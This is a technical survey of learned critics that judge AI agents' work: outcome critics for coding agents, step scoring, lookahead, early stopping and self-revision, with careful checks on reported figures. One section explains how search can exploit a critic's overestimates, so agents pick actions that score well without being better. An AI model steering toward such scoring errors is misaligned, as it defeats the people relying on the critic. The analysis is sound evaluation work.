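### A critic trained on the code that developers kept

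The makers of OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents, trained a small critic on records of people using the platform, whereas a general model's only information about how agents fail comes from its prompt. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided about 38,000 conversations into some 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent marks the work as finished.

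These segments have no hidden tests, so the researchers needed another sign of success. They preferred *code survival*, the share of the lines written in a segment that remain in the final merged version. The alternative was whether the developers merged the pull request, the proposed set of changes to which the segment contributed. But a pull request may combine work from several segments, including some that was later replaced. In the most successful version of the critic, a segment counted as a success only if all of its lines survived.

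Only about 4% of segments had a survival label. To learn from the rest, Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 mark every segment for 24 features, such as insufficient testing, repeating a failed action, or a user asking to undo the work. o3's input did not include whether the code survived. They then trained the critic, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, to predict the features for every segment and survival where it was known. The critic takes about a second to judge a segment, while o3 took 17 seconds to mark the features. But the critic reads only the last 64,000 tokens of a record, and more than a tenth of the real segments were longer than that. The part it misses may include the user's request.

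The features predicted test results much better than they predicted survival. On SWE-bench, attempts that o3 marked as incomplete succeeded 21 points less often than others. In real use, the same mark was almost unrelated to the outcome, but attempts with a request to undo the work succeeded 13 points less often.

OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports a ranking accuracy of 0.69 for the critic trained on survival and 0.58 for the one trained on merging, where 0.5 is guessing. The difference doesn't quite support the paper's claim that survival is the better training signal, because Wang and colleagues tested each critic on the outcome it had learned to predict, and survival may simply be easier to predict. Without the 24 features, the two accuracies were almost equal, at 0.65 and 0.64. The result is clearer for critics trained only on benchmark attempts, which scored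 0.45 to 0.48 on real outcomes, no better than guessing. Their training set was small, with 4,238 attempts, so critics trained on more benchmark data might do better.

Wang and colleagues tested selection on eight attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. They reported results for the 148 tasks on which some attempts succeeded and others failed. On these tasks, a random choice was correct 57.9% of the time, and the critic's choice was correct 73.8% of the time. A critic trained on survival without the 24 features reached 63.6%, and one trained only on benchmark attempts reached 45.6%, well below random choice.

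Much of the 15.9-point gain may come from mixing the two models. The critic beat a random choice by 3.9 points when choosing among four attempts by Sonnet alone, and by 2.6 points among four by Opus alone. With four attempts from the combined pool, the gain was 14.8 points. A critic can do well on a combined pool by recognising the attempts of whichever model is better at these tasks, which doesn't help a developer who uses only one model. As with the three-model pool for LLM-as-a-Verifier, the natural baseline is to always submit the better model's attempt.

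The same critic can also reduce the number of attempts. The system makes one attempt at a time and stops as soon as the critic's score exceeds 0.5, or after eight attempts. It made 1.35 attempts on average and beat a random choice by 17.7 points. Wang and colleagues report this as an 83% reduction compared with always making eight attempts, but it is 35% more than making one. The 17.7-point gain is also hard to interpret, because the critic that chose worse than chance among eight attempts still gained 12.9 points by the same measure. Something other than good ranking must therefore contribute to the result.

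### A critic trained on test results

The OpenHands critic returns predictions without reasons. In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a larger model, based on Qwen3-30B, to write an analysis of a coding trajectory, followed by a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent resolved the issue. Their data came from a public collection of 258,000 attempts by one agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B running in OpenHands, with test results for each. They removed attempts that were very long or had no patch, and held out a fifth of the issues, with all their attempts, for testing.

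Training had two stages. In the first, GPT-5.5 acted as a teacher. For each of several thousand issues, it compared one successful and one failed attempt and summarised how each proceeded, what mistakes it contained and why it succeeded or failed. The decisive difference is easier to identify when both attempts are available. Hu and Chong then rewrote each analysis to refer to a single attempt, because the finished critic would see only one. The critic learned to imitate 10,390 of these analyses.

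In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model judged more than 100,000 further attempts without a teacher. It wrote eight analyses of each attempt, and each analysis earned +1 if its final answer agreed with the tests and −1 if it didn't, regardless of its reasoning. Training made the better-scoring analyses more likely.

Accuracy on the 43,445 test attempts rose from 57% for the original model to 66% after the first stage and 78% after the second. But 66% of these attempts had passed their tests, so a critic that always answered yes would also have been 66% accurate. The error rates show the progress better:

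| Model | Successes accepted (TPR) | Failures accepted (FPR) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85% | 85% | 66% |
| After imitation | 67% | 38% | 78% |
| After reinforcement learning | 85% | 36% | 82% |

The original model's verdicts were uninformative. It correctly identified only 51 of 14,704 failures, and many of its answers were unusable because they broke the required format. After training to imitate the teacher, it rejected many more failures but also a third of the successes. Reinforcement learning then led it to accept most of those successes again, but hardly changed the share of failures it accepted.

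With these rates, a yes from the finished critic multiplies the odds of success by about 2.4. This means 70% of accepted attempts are correct if the agent succeeds half the time, and 21% if it succeeds one time in ten. Among the three sources of tasks, accuracy was 82% on the largest, SWE-Smith, but 62% on the smallest, R2E-Gym, where always answering yes would have scored 68%.

Hu and Chong didn't test the critic on choosing among attempts. A yes or no is too coarse for that, but the probability the critic gives to "yes" might provide a ranking, much as LLM-as-a-Verifier uses the probabilities of marks. It is unclear how the critic would judge other agents, because every attempt in training and testing came from the same model and setup.

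### Comparing results on different sets of tasks

The OpenHands critic's 73.8% and LLM-as-a-Verifier's 78.2% both come from SWE-bench Verified, but they can't be compared directly because the OpenHands figure covers only tasks on which some attempts succeeded and others failed. The LLM-as-a-Verifier figure also includes tasks on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, where the critic's choice makes no difference.

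The earlier example, in which an agent succeeded in five, two, one and none of its five attempts at four tasks, shows the effect. Suppose a critic picks a correct attempt on the second task and a wrong one on the third. Over all four tasks it scores 50%, compared with 40% for a random choice, a gain of 10 points. Over the two mixed tasks alone, the same choices also score 50%, but a random choice scores 30%, so the gain is 20 points.

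The critic recovers 29% of the headroom whether the score covers all four tasks or only the two mixed ones. A perfect critic would score 75% on all four and 100% on the mixed two, so the critic recovers 10 of 35 points in the first case and 20 of 70 in the second. Tasks without mixed outcomes add nothing to the gain or the headroom, so excluding them raises both by the same factor.

The OpenHands critic gained 15.9 of a possible 42.1 points, or about 38% of the headroom. Spread over all 500 tasks, the gain is about 4.7 points, which agrees with the 73.2% for a random choice and 77.8% for the critic that Wang and colleagues report elsewhere, apparently for the whole benchmark. The critic recovered about the same share of headroom as LLM-as-a-Verifier did on Terminal-Bench, and a larger share than LLM-as-a-Verifier did on SWE-bench Verified. This doesn't show that the OpenHands critic is better,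 because it chose among eight attempts by two models instead of three attempts by three models, and the share depends on how easily a critic can tell the attempts apart. A fair comparison would give both critics the same attempts.

### When the tests are wrong

All these SWE-bench figures use the benchmark's tests as ground truth. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, those that o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 tasks, which is 59.4% of those audited and about a sixth of the benchmark.

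Most of the faults were of two kinds. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not have. For example, one task is to make a code-analysis tool take account of type hints in Python programs. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't request. In one of these tasks, the description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also check for two others that the original developers fixed at the same time.

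When a test rejects a sound patch, the benchmark records a failure, so a critic that accepts the patch appears to be wrong. Suppose an agent produces 600 sound patches and 400 faulty ones, and the tests fail all the faulty patches and 60 of the sound ones. A critic that accepts every sound patch and 40 of the faulty ones has a true false positive rate of 10%. But it has accepted 100 of the 460 patches that failed the tests, so its measured false positive rate is 22%.

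Faulty tests may affect selection results more than the figure of one sixth suggests. If a test is so narrow that every attempt fails, the task doesn't affect the choice. But when one attempt happens to use the expected name and the others don't, the task counts as mixed, and the critic has to guess which of several sound patches matches a test it can't see. OpenAI looked for faults among tasks that a model solved inconsistently, which are the tasks most likely to have mixed outcomes. Even if only half of the 82 faulty tasks were among the 148 that Wang and colleagues used, they would make up more than a quarter of that set. Even a critic with good judgment could not then recover some of the apparent headroom.

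OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or details of the description for some tasks, which means they had seen them in training. A model that remembers the fix can supply the unmentioned name, which it couldn't work out by judgment alone. Two of those three models were among the agents in the SWE-bench experiment with LLM-as-a-Verifier, and one was among the agents that the OpenHands critic judged. A critic that remembers the fix could also prefer the attempt that resembles it, and so appear more accurate than it would on a new repository.

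Tests also pass some patches that they should reject. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four active maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects review patches that had passed the tests, and reported that the maintainers would not have merged many of them. If a critic rejects such a patch, perhaps because it is hard to maintain, the critic's score falls even though the project's maintainers might agree with it.

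The same errors affect training, because a critic that learns from test results is rewarded for predicting the tests' verdicts even when they are wrong. SWE-Critix took its tasks from three other collections, so OpenAI's figures don't apply to it, but any similar faults in their tests would also distort its reward. Code survival doesn't rely on hidden tests, but it has its own errors, since developers may rewrite sound code for reasons unrelated to its quality or keep a bug they haven't noticed.

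Epoch AI's page for *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then did a similar audit of that benchmark. For research on critics, replacing the benchmark only partly solves the problem, because a few faulty tests could still create or hide a gain of two or three points. It would be more direct to have engineers review the tasks that some trajectories pass and others fail, since only those can affect the result. In the OpenHands experiment on SWE-bench Verified, that would have been 148 tasks, only slightly more than OpenAI audited.

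## Scoring steps while the agent is working

A critic that scores each step can change the course of an attempt before it ends. It receives the task, the history *s*, and an action *a* that the agent proposes or has just taken, and it returns a number. This number can represent any of several quantities, and a critic that estimates one well may mislead a system that needs another.

### What a step score measures

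A step score may record whether an action is *correct*, meaning that it fits the instructions and the state of the environment. It may instead estimate the action's *value*, Q(s, a), which is the probability that the attempt will succeed if the agent takes action a in state s and then continues as usual. Or it may measure *progress*, Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the probability of success before the agent picks an action. V(s) is an average over the actions the agent might pick, so progress is positive when an action is better than the agent's average choice.

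Suppose an agent working on the slow query has a 60% chance of success. It lists a directory it has already listed, overwrites its draft query by mistake, and then restores the draft from the terminal's history.

| Step | Correct? | Progress | Value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the directory again | Yes | 0 | 60% |
| Overwrites the draft | No | −20 points | 40% |
| Restores the draft | Yes | +20 points | 60% |

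A system that blocks only incorrect actions would let the agent keep listing the directory indefinitely. One that stops an attempt when its value falls below 30% would not stop for the overwritten draft, which may be sensible because the agent can still recover. A progress score detects the mistake, but it also rewards the repair as if it were new progress. Some critics label each step only as productive or unproductive, so the useless step and the harmful one get the same label.

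Labels based on the final result make these meanings even harder to separate. If the attempt succeeds, every step in it is labeled a success, including the overwriting. Over many attempts, such labels average out to the value, but a critic trained on few examples may score overwriting drafts as harmless. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) avoids some of this confusion with a reviewer prompt that has separate questions for whether each step by a customer-service agent matters for the task's success and whether it was a mistake.

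### Choosing the next action

*Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026) presents VEGAS, a method that uses a correctness score to choose actions for simulated household robots. At each step, the agent samples 16 candidate actions, along with its reasoning for each. The critic judges every candidate five times, writing out its reasons before each yes or no. A candidate's score is the share of yes verdicts, so four yeses and one no give 0.8. The robot carries out only the candidate with the highest score.

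Recordings of household tasks rarely include failures, so they give a critic few mistakes to learn from. Singhi and colleagues started with about 4,500 successful trajectories for the LangR benchmark and 6,500 for ALFRED. They had OpenAI's o3 write a failed version of each trajectory and explain whether each action was correct. In one failed version, a robot that must fetch a tennis racket tries to pick it up before finding it. They then trained the critic by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that reads images and text, on equal numbers of correct and incorrect actions. The agent was a separately fine-tuned copy of the same model.

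The critic's verdict is about whether a step is correct, but its explanations also cover whether the step makes progress. In one example, the agent is told to put a book on "the large comfortable lounging spot", which in that room is the sofa. The critic rejects a search for an armchair because it would not advance the goal, even though the search would work.

| | LangR | EB-ALFRED |
|---|---|---|
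| Agent alone | 65% | 44% |
| With the untrained model as critic | 64% | 44% |
| With the trained critic | 71% | 49% |

The untrained critic gained nothing from the same procedure, so the improvement comes from training the critic, not from sampling more actions. But the untrained critics in these experiments had only 3 or 4 billion parameters, and a much larger model might not need the training. With the trained critic, success rose from 25% to 34% on LangR tasks with several objects but fell from 48% to 41% on ALFRED tasks that describe an object by its appearance, a drop of three or four tasks out of 50.

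The small critic also raised success on EB-ALFRED from 30% to 38% when a much larger agent, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, chose the candidates. That agent had no training on household tasks, so part of the gain may come from the critic's familiarity with the benchmark's rules.

Removing the camera image from the critic's input barely changed the success rate, which stayed at 71% on LangR and fell to 47.5% on EB-ALFRED. The critic could still read the agent's own description of the scene, but without the image it can't tell when that description is wrong. The agent therefore probably misreads what it sees on few of the tasks in these benchmarks.

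### Estimating how an unfinished attempt will end

An earlier critic, described in *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, February 2025), is a language model trained to predict the value of a state, which is the average final reward when an agent continues from it. The training labels come from an agent that explores each task as a branching tree. From a given point, the agent tries several actions, finishes the task several times from each resulting state, and averages the final rewards. If a robot has picked up the wrong object but two of four continuations still succeed, the state gets a value of 0.5. The search favours branches that have done well or that it has seldom visited, and uses each new result to update the values of earlier states.

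The critic was trained on three kinds of task (online shopping, household tasks and science experiments) and tested on nine tasks. With Llama 3 8B as the agent, choosing among five finished attempts raised the average score from 52.7 to 61.5, but this isn't evidence about steering the agent while it works. The steering method was a beam search that keeps five unfinished attempts, samples five next actions for each, and keeps the best five of the 25 resulting states. It scored 63.3, only 1.8 points more than choosing among finished attempts, although it sampled more actions. It did better on five of the nine tasks and worse on the other four.

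Most of these scores measure how much of a task the agent completed, not whether it succeeded. The baseline is a single attempt in which the agent always takes its most probable action, so the results don't show how much of the possible improvement the critic achieved. But training clearly mattered, since an untrained language model choosing among the five attempts averaged 52.1, slightly below the single attempt.

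### Steering an agent that can't go back

Beam search needs several copies of the environment in different states. A text game can provide them, but the containers used for software tasks can't be saved and restored reliably (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025, *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*). Restoring one can break the links between running programs. Repeating all the earlier commands in a new container takes time and may not produce the same state.

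They therefore used *one-step lookahead*, in which the system runs only the candidate action with the highest estimated value. To train the critics, they collected 80,000 trajectories on 6,500 software issues and labelled them with test results. They tested both lookahead and selection among finished attempts on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

| | Fine-tuned Qwen agent | GPT-4o agent |
|---|---|---|
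| No critic | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| Lookahead | 32.4% | 29.2% |
| Best of five attempts | 32.3% | 34.0% |
| Lookahead and best of five | 40.0% | 40.0% |

Each task is worth two points, so the smaller differences in the table could easily change with another set of tasks. In all these runs, the system restarted the agent up to ten times if it ended without submitting a solution. On the full benchmark, the Qwen agent reached 40.8% with eight candidates per step and 15 attempts. Combining lookahead and selection worked better than using either alone, so they evidently help in different ways.

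### When search exploits the critic's errors

The paper grew out of work at Nebius, a cloud-computing company that also describes the method's failures. Nebius' 2024 post *Leveraging training and search for better software engineering agents* reports that lookahead's results improved with up to four candidate actions per step, but not with more. Choosing among more finished attempts didn't steadily improve results either. Nebius attributes this to unusual trajectories that the critic had not learned to judge and sometimes rated far too highly. A later Nebius post, *Reasoning critics enable better parallel search for software engineering agents*, reports that during lookahead the predicted values of failed attempts rose as the attempts went on.

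An agent that chooses the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick one that the critic has overestimated. Suppose every candidate action has a true value of 0.4, and each estimate is independently either 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low, with equal probability. With one candidate, the average estimate is 0.4. With four, at least one estimate is too high 94% of the time, and the average estimate for the chosen action rises to about 0.58, although the agent is no more likely to succeed.

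More candidates make results worse only if the overrated actions are also bad. Suppose one action in a hundred ruins the attempt but gets a higher score than any sound action. Four candidates will include such an action 4% of the time, and fifty will include one 39% of the time.

The rising scores are weaker evidence of this than they seem. Nebius trained its critics to predict a discounted reward, which shrinks with the number of steps left in the attempt. The 2024 critic's discount was 0.85 per step, so success ten steps away counts for 20% of the full reward and success two steps away counts for 72%. Even an accurate critic's predictions would therefore rise towards the end of an attempt if the chance of success stayed the same. The decline in results as the number of attempts grows is more direct evidence. In the 2024 experiments, that decline disappeared when lookahead guided the attempts,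 perhaps because lookahead produced fewer unusual trajectories.

One remedy is to run the search, add the new trajectories to the training data, retrain the critic and repeat, but Nebius considers this expensive. It instead trained critics to reason in writing before giving a verdict, and penalized them for accepting failed attempts. One of these critics had a better balance of errors than the earlier kind. But the new critics judge only whole trajectories, so the experiment doesn't show whether written reasoning would prevent the problem during lookahead.

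### Progress from two versions of one model

The critics so far needed labels, whether from o3, a tree search or tests. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, from June 2026, takes a step score from an agent's own training instead. Developers usually improve a language model by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results but penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier version. If training finds the best possible balance, the probability of an action in the new model, π, is its probability in the old one, π_ref, multiplied by exp(A/β). Here β is the strength of the penalty and A is the advantage of the action over the alternatives. Rearranging gives the score, called *progress advantage*:

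A(s, a) = β · log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)).

Suppose training raised one action's probability from 10% to 30% and lowered another's from 50% to 45%. With β set to 1, the first action scores 1.10 and the second −0.11, although the agent is still more likely to choose the second.

The paper tested the score mainly on finished attempts, by combining the scores of each attempt's tokens. The table gives average success rates over four benchmarks, with eight attempts per task.

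| | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among eight | 33.1% | 54.7% |
| Choice by progress advantage | 38.8% | 62.1% |
| At least one success in eight | 45.4% | 67.5% |

The method captured about half the headroom without training a critic. Almost all the benefit over a single attempt came from two benchmarks, online shopping and airline customer service. On the other two, a single attempt that always took the most probable token did at least as well. The researchers picked the best way of combining the token scores for each task, which makes the results look better than a developer could expect on a new task. They report that one fixed rule still beat the alternatives.

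Single-step scoring was tested by checking whether the lowest-scoring step in a failed attempt was the decisive error. On one of two collections of failures, progress advantage did nearly as well as a model trained specifically to find such errors.

The formula assumes that training reached its optimum and that the old model is the one training started from. Developers rarely release that version, so the researchers mostly used a public base model instead. In a controlled test on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the score selected a successful attempt for all 64 puzzles when it was computed with the true starting model. With the base model, it improved on a random choice by only 4.1 points. The method also requires the probabilities from both versions, which rules out most commercial models.

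### A critic with a memory

Another way to avoid step labels is to let the critic learn from its past estimates and their outcomes. In *Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a critic estimates the probability that each proposed action will advance the task before the agent takes it. After the attempt, a language model reads the whole trajectory and labels each action productive or unproductive by a majority of five votes. The system stores each label with the task, the situation, the action, the result and the critic's original estimate. When the agent later proposes a similar action, the system gives the critic two similar productive actions and two similar unproductive ones from the store, so the critic can compare its past estimates with what happened.

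Zeng and colleagues mainly measured *calibration error*, the average gap between the critic's estimates and the actual share of productive actions. If the critic gives each action in a group an 80% chance of being productive, but only 30% of them are, the gap for that group is 0.5. The method had the lowest error, or tied for it, in all twelve combinations of four benchmarks and three models. Its largest reduction in error relative to the best alternative was 53.8%, on command-line tasks with GPT-4.1.

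On Mind2Web, a set of recorded web tasks, the memory cut GPT-5.4's calibration error from 0.318 to 0.176. But the probability that the model scored a productive action above an unproductive one rose only from 0.672 to 0.704. The memory therefore corrected the general level of the scores more than their order, and choosing between actions depends on the order.

A critic can also easily be well calibrated without judging individual actions. In one of the Mind2Web tests, only 19.4% of actions counted as productive. A critic that gave every action a 19.4% chance of being productive would be useless for choosing between them, but it would have no calibration error. Its Brier score, the mean squared error of its estimates, would be 0.156, lower than the 0.169 to 0.294 that Zeng and colleagues report for their method on this benchmark.

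The definition of a productive action affected the ranking result more than the memory did. The Mind2Web labels required a match with the recorded reference action, so a different route to the same page counted as unproductive. When a more permissive language-model judge supplied the labels, the same scores ranked actions correctly with probability 0.835 instead of 0.704.

To estimate the effect on whole tasks, Zeng and colleagues simulated a perfect reviewer who corrects the three lowest-scoring actions in each Mind2Web task. This raised the share of tasks with every action correct from 2.1% to 23.7%. Choosing the actions by the critic's plain stated confidence instead raised it to 22.8%, and choosing them perfectly raised it to 34.9%. The simulation leaves the rest of the trajectory unchanged, whereas a real correction would lead the agent to different pages.

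### Stopping a failing attempt

A system can also use step scores to abandon an attempt that is going badly, for example by stopping when a score falls below a threshold. But every additional check is another chance to stop a good attempt. If each of 20 checks had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of the attempts that would have succeeded would be stopped.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, a method first posted in December 2025, control this error over the whole attempt. Their *false alarm rate* is the share of attempts that the system stops although they would have succeeded. It equals one minus the TPR, so it is not the false positive rate. After each step *t*, the method computes

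M = p₀(S₁, …, Sₜ) / p₁(S₁, …, Sₜ),

where S₁ to Sₜ are the critic's scores so far, p₀ is how likely that sequence of scores is in a failing attempt, and p₁ is how likely it is in a successful one.

Suppose the critic gives each step a low or high score, independently of the other steps. In failing attempts 60% of scores are low, and in successful ones 20% are. The running product M starts at 1. Each low score multiplies it by 0.6/0.2, or 3, and each high score multiplies it by 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The scores low, low, high, low therefore take M to 3, 9, 4.5 and 13.5. By Ville's inequality, M ever reaches 1/α in at most a fraction α of successful attempts, however many steps they take. To keep the false alarm rate at or below 10%, the system can stop an attempt when M reaches 10, which happens here after the fourth step.

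In practice nobody knows the two probabilities, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate M from past attempts with known results, using a simple statistical model for each step. Because the estimate may be wrong, they replace the threshold of 1/α with one based on a separate set of successful attempts. They record the highest M that each attempt reached and set the threshold near the top of these values. With 100 such attempts, a limit of 10% on false alarms and 90% confidence, the threshold is the 95th-lowest value, so the rule would have stopped five of the 100. With the same limit and confidence but fewer than 22 successful attempts, the method never stops an attempt.

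With the chosen confidence, the false alarm rate for new attempts is guaranteed to stay below the limit. This guarantee requires the new attempts to come from the same distribution as the old ones, so a developer who changes the agent, the critic or the mix of tasks has to collect new data. The limit applies to the average across all tasks, so the rule could still stop far more than 10% of the successful attempts at one difficult kind of task. The guarantee does not cover how many failures the system catches, which depends on how informative the critic's scores are.

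Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and question answering. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, they set the limit at 40%. The method stopped 31% of successful attempts and 78% of failing ones. With the same nominal limit, using the critic's scores directly stopped 84% of failing attempts but also 60% of successful ones.

On competition mathematics, the method saved only 16% of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. That is a poor tradeoff unless the system can use the saved tokens for new attempts, an option Sadhuka and colleagues leave to future work. Stopping early is probably more useful for agents whose attempts take hours or whose mistakes do damage, but the experiments did not include such agents.

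### The cost of judging every step

A step critic usually has to reread the history each time. Suppose an attempt has 50 steps of 1,000 tokens each. A critic that judges once at the end reads 50,000 tokens, while one that judges after every step reads 1,000, then 2,000, and so on, for a total of 1,275,000, about 25 times as many. Reusing computation for the unchanged part of the history avoids some of this work. Judging only every tenth step reduces the total to 150,000 tokens, but the agent may then build on a mistake for up to nine steps before the critic sees it.

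Comparing several candidates per step multiplies the number of model calls. With 16 candidates and five verdicts on each, VEGAS makes 96 calls per step, 16 by the agent and 80 by the critic. Singhi and colleagues report that running these calls in parallel keeps the time per step to 8 seconds, compared with 3 seconds for a single action. The developer still pays for all 96 calls.

Selecting among finished attempts instead requires the agent to do the whole task several times. For the Qwen agent that Zainullina and colleagues tested, lookahead and the best of five attempts gave almost the same success rate. If an attempt takes 50 steps and lookahead considers four candidates at each, the system runs 50 actions and the critic scores 200 candidates. Choosing the best of five attempts requires 250 actions but only five judgments. Lookahead is therefore likely to be more efficient when actions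 are slow, such as compiling a large program, and selection when actions are quick and the critic needs a lot of compute. OpenHands' early stopping, which ends the series once a finished attempt scores well, also needs only one judgment per attempt.

An agent that sends emails or changes a live database can't make five attempts and keep one. Its developer could instead have the critic judge only the actions that can't be undone, which would avoid most of the critic calls needed to score every step.

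## Criticism that the agent uses to revise its work

A critic's comments improve an agent's work only if the critic detects an error and describes it correctly, and the agent then fixes the error without breaking anything that was already correct.

In the slow-query task, the critic would have to notice that the agent's comparison proved nothing and explain that the reference output came from an altered database, rather than object, for instance, that the new query was still too slow. The agent would then have to write a query that breaks ties properly. If the critic raised the same objection to the sound attempt, the agent would have to leave that query unchanged.

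Suppose 60 of an agent's 100 first results are correct. The critic detects half of the 40 errors and describes 80% of those correctly, and the agent then repairs 75% of the errors it has a correct description of. That fixes 12 results. If the review also leads the agent to spoil 5% of the correct results, it loses 3, and the success rate rises from 60% to 69%. In general, the gain is

(1 − p)·d·c·r − p·h,

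where p is the initial success rate, d, c and r are the rates of detection, correct description and repair, and h is the share of correct results that the agent spoils. If d, c or r is zero, revision can only do harm. The gain also depends on where the agent starts. With the same rates, an agent that begins at 90% gains 3 points and loses 4.5. (The formula omits lucky repairs, in which the agent fixes an error despite a wrong description.)

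### Reflexion and Self-Refine

Two papers from March 2023 made revision popular. In one of them, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent retried failed tasks with its own written diagnosis in the prompt. The way the system detected failure differed from task to task, and this difference later became the main subject of a dispute.

On 100 questions from HotPotQA, the system compared each answer with the correct one, and the agent retried only the questions it had got wrong. The share of questions that GPT-4 with a Wikipedia search tool answered correctly rose from 39% to 51%. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the game signalled when a task was complete. In one version, the system declared failure when the agent repeated an action more than three times with the same response or took more than 30 actions. The agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over twelve trials,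 and Shinn and colleagues reported a 22-point improvement over restarting without a diagnosis. In both experiments, an outside signal ended the process as soon as the agent succeeded, so revision could not turn a correct result into a wrong one.

A diagnosis could help even when it was partly wrong. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It took the mug from the first desk, overlooked the lamp beside it and searched elsewhere. In its diagnosis, the agent wrongly blamed the order of its steps but also recorded where the lamp was. On the next attempt, it went to that desk, took the mug first as before, and succeeded.

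On programming tasks, the agent had no access to the benchmark's tests. GPT-4 wrote up to six tests of its own, ran them, and revised the program if any failed. Success rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval but fell from 80% to 77% on MBPP. The quality of GPT-4's tests seems to explain the difference. Of the programs that passed them, about 1% were wrong on HumanEval and 16% on MBPP. Of the MBPP programs that failed them, 59% were correct.

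A smaller experiment, on 50 hard problems in the Rust language, varied the parts of the method:

| What GPT-4 could use | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Neither tests nor a diagnosis | 60% |
| Diagnosis, no tests | 52% |
| Tests, no diagnosis | 60% |
| Tests and diagnosis | 68% |

Each eight-point gap is only four problems, but the results are consistent with what the agent had in each of the four conditions. Without tests, the agent couldn't tell when a program was finished and went on to damage working ones. Without a written diagnosis, its changes didn't address the errors that the tests revealed.

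*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses no outside signal. A single model writes a draft, comments on it and revises it, for up to four rounds, guided by examples of specific and usable comments. The gains were large on open-ended tasks: GPT-4's revised dialogue replies won 74.6% of comparisons against its first drafts. On school mathematics, the three models tested gained between zero and 0.2 points.

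In mathematics, the critic failed to detect errors. ChatGPT said "everything looks good" about 94% of solutions, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong, so it must have approved at least three quarters of the wrong ones. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain exceeded five points. A dialogue reply is easier to improve because it has no single correct version, so the critic doesn't need to find a hidden error and revision risks less damage.

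Madaan and colleagues also read 35 failed revisions from two tasks, solving math problems and making code faster, and found that the feedback was usually at fault. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of cases and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. The model carried out a good suggestion incorrectly in only 6%.

### The same methods without outside feedback

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares two versions of self-correction. In one, as in earlier experiments, the system used the correct answer to decide when to stop. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) makes a similar comparison on puzzles whose solutions a simple program can check.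 For up to 15 rounds, GPT-4 either criticised its own solutions or received the program's verdict and the first error the program found. The table shows GPT-4's results in both papers.

| Task | First answer | After its own criticism | With a reliable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| Commonsense questions | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| Game of 24 (make 24 from four numbers) | 5% | 3% | 38% |
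| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% |
| Blocksworld (plan how to stack blocks) | 40% | 55% | 87% |
| Blocksworld with disguised names | 4% | 0% | 8% |

Checking against the correct answers detects errors and also stops the model from changing an answer that is already correct. Without this check, GPT-3.5 changed correct answers on the mathematics problems more often than it corrected wrong ones. The check reveals even more on multiple-choice questions, because a model that learns its answer is wrong can pick from the remaining options. On the commonsense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% when the correct answers determined whether it revised, but fell to 41.8% when it relied on its own review.

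Some of this damage came from the wording of the request, because asking a model to find the problems with its answer implies that there are some. Neutral wording removed most of the harm but didn't improve accuracy. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo only to verify its answer and explain, its accuracy on 200 mathematics problems went from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one problem.

Huang and colleagues also traced one of Self-Refine's successes to its first prompt. The task was to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the later request for feedback made clear that all of them had to appear. When the first prompt stated this requirement, GPT-3.5's first drafts covered 81.8% of the concepts, and revising them lowered coverage to 75.1%. Under the original prompt, coverage after revision was 61.1%.

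The comparison also depends on how much computation each method uses. When three copies of a model debated their answers over two rounds, producing nine responses in all, they reached 83.0% accuracy on school mathematics. A majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

Stechly and colleagues measured GPT-4's verdicts separately from its revisions. In graph colouring, where neighbouring points must have different colours, GPT-4 rejected almost every solution, including 93% of the wrong ones and 113 of the 118 correct ones. In ordinary Blocksworld, the only puzzle where self-criticism helped, it rejected 15% of correct plans and accepted 19% of wrong ones.

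One study concludes that the content of criticism matters little, because asking GPT-4 the same question afresh, up to 15 times, until a checking program accepted an answer kept most of the gain. This holds for three of the four puzzles tested. In the fourth, Blocksworld, a correct description of the error helped a great deal. Accuracy reached 87% when the criticism named the first error, compared with 68% for fresh attempts and 60% for a bare verdict of "wrong".

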